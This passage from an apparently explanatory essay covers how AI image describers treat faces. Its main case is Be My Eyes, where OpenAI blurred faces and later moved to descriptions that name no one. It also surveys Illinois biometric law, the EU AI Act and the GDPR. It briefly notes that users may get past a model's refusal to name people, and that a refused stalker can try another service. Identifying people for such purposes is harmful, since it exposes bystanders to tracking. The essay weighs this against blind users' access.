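The sum leaves out some harms that occur without a harmful request. Privacy International warns that geolocation may discourage people from speaking freely or gathering. Someone who avoids a demonstration because a photo might reveal their attendance is harmed even if nobody tries to locate such a photo. The sum also gives every refusal the same weight, although some people depend on the refused skill far more than others.

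### Be My Eyes and the blurred faces

Be My Eyes has connected blind and low-vision people with sighted volunteers since 2015. OpenAI reports that as Be My Eyes expanded its test of Be My AI from nearly 200 people to 16,000 in 2023, testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of people they met, people in social media posts, and themselves. One tester valued hearing descriptions of relatives, including some who had died.

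During the test, OpenAI began masking faces in the pictures, so the app still described the surroundings but stopped describing the people. OpenAI was worried about more than the model naming celebrities. The Decoder notes that a model can also misjudge a stranger's gender or emotional state, which could lead to many complaints from a large user base.

Many users could not tell what the rule was. In a discussion on AppleVis (2023), a forum for blind users of Apple products, one person had turned off location services and used a VPN, but the app still blocked the images. Another said the app's inconsistent treatment of photos with people in them was discrimination. A third replied that the app had never fully described faces.

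Be My Eyes responded on 18 September with *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). The company acknowledged legitimate privacy concerns but distinguished describing a face from identifying the person. It argued that without basic descriptions, blind people find it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. It also warned that the app might refuse some pictures altogether while the two companies worked on a solution.

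A week later, OpenAI announced its plan for descriptions without names. The same day, Be My Eyes began the wider release (*Announcing 'Be My AI'*, 2023), which reached all iPhone users first and started on Android in December.

Be My Eyes gives its latest position in *Using Be My AI*, a help page still online in August 2026. The app can describe pictures containing faces, but it does not identify people or give detailed information about them. It still blurs faces in Illinois because of the state's biometric law. The page describes that 2008 law as 15 years old, so this part probably dates from about 2023 and may not reflect all later changes to the app.

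Equal treatment is a good argument for letting models describe people to blind users. A sighted person in the same room can already see that a man has grey hair and is smiling, so telling a blind person reveals nothing he was hiding from those around him. The argument is weaker for names, because sighted people recognise their friends but cannot name every stranger on a train. Equal treatment would therefore support an app that recognises friends who have agreed to it, but not one that identifies everybody.

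Descriptions can also do harm without naming anyone. Milagros Costabel, a blind journalist, wrote about using Be My Eyes as a mirror. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* summarises the concern that a model trained on conventional standards of beauty may affect how its users feel about themselves. This concern supports training the model to describe a face without rating it, but is a poor reason to withhold the description.

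Refusal training can teach a model not to name people while still letting it describe them, although a user may get past the refusal. OpenAI chose this less certain protection because blurring faces withheld too much information from the app's intended users.

### What the law already settles

Illinois law makes blurring more attractive because the Biometric Information Privacy Act regulates the collection of biometric data, whether or not a company uses the data to name anyone. The act's definition, restated in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3292*, a bill to amend the act, covers a "scan of hand or face geometry" but excludes photographs and physical descriptions such as height and hair colour.

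These exclusions support Be My Eyes' view that its descriptions are lawful. But a court could still ask whether the model scans a face's geometry to describe it. The answer is not obvious, because a VLM turns the whole picture into vectors and makes no separate face template.

If the law does apply, a company has to explain the purpose and duration of the collection in writing and obtain written consent. It can hardly do this for passers-by in a blind person's photo. According to Oberoi's *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies*, damages are $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. At the lower rate, unlawful scans of 10,000 people would cost $10 million, which helps explain why Be My Eyes is so cautious.

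The financial risk has fallen somewhat. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one award from a company for repeated scans made in the same way, whereas previously each scan could bring a separate award. A federal appeals court has applied the amendment to older cases too, and Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect smaller settlements.

Other recent cases test how far the law reaches:

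- On 30 September 2026, a judge refused to end a suit over the faceprints that Apple's Photos app makes. Rijo (2026), in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*, reports the ruling that encrypted data in Apple's cloud still counts as Apple's under the law. Encryption alone may therefore not protect a company that stores face templates.
- In October, an Illinois resident sued over SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok, alleging that it keeps faceprints without written consent, according to MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026). The suit concerns photos that users upload for editing, as Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans* explains, so it could help clarify when a general AI service collects biometric data.
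- Two suits filed on 9 October accuse the delivery robot companies Coco and Serve of scanning customers' faces and hands, and also people their robots pass on the pavement. Both companies deny the allegations.

The European Union's AI Act addresses face-search engines. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer that trains a general VLM on captioned pictures does not normally build such a database, so the ban probably does not cover a model that learns to recognize some faces during training.

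The Act also bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. It defines such identification as comparing people's biometric data with a reference database. A VLM connected to a face-search engine has such a database, unlike one that recalls a celebrity's face on its own. Another ban covers systems that use biometric data to deduce someone's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. It would not cover a guess about religion based on a picture on the wall, because the picture is not biometric data.

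The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers more of these skills. It gives a photo special protection as biometric data only when someone processes it with technical means that can identify a person uniquely. Inferred facts can also have special protection. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing a partner's name can reveal sensitive data if it indirectly discloses someone's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a company that infers an illness from a walking frame in a photo is probably processing health data, which the GDPR forbids without explicit consent or another specific justification.

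A home address is personal data if it relates to an identifiable person, even though it is not in these special categories. A company therefore needs a legal basis for working it out from a photo. The exemption for personal use does not cover the company that provides the tool.

These laws regulate facial analysis much more than photo geolocation. The AI Act does not explicitly ban working out where a photo was taken, and Illinois's law does not cover it. Within the limits of data protection law, developers still largely decide how precisely a model may locate a house.

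### The case for open access

Privacy International wants governments and developers to close this gap. In a February 2026 report from a project funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, it calls for urgent attention to accountability and for harmonised approaches to risk assessment, mitigation and governance. One practical reason for common rules is that a stalker refused by three services can still turn to a fourth that answers. Common rules could stop companies from gaining customers by being less careful, though people would still have the free models they have already downloaded.

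The organisation also accepts that geolocation can help investigative journalists, who use it to check whether a video of an attack comes from the town named in the caption. A wrong location can discredit true evidence or spread a false accusation, so a faster first guess is valuable even if somebody still has to confirm it with maps and satellite images.

A developer could give exact answers only to approved users, but large newsrooms and police forces would qualify more easily than freelancers or volunteers. In some countries, the people best placed to document state abuses could hardly ask the state to confirm that they are journalists. Selling only to governments, with an exception for businesses, as Raven's maker does, keeps out most stalkers but does nothing to prevent the covert surveillance and discriminatory policing that Privacy International also warns about.

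Open access also benefits the privacy of blind people, who have often had to show their post and belongings to somebody else. One person quoted by the American Foundation for the Blind said that Be My AI added "another layer of dignity" because it let blind people do such tasks more anonymously. With a model that reads background text, for example, a blind person can read a letter from a clinic without a neighbour learning about the illness.

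Be My Eyes limits this benefit by telling users not to send the app sensitive personal or financial information, and recommends asking a trusted friend or relative instead. It also warns them not to rely on the app for medicine labels. A more reliable model that ran on the user's own phone would remove much of the reason for both warnings, but would be harder for a developer to monitor or restrict.
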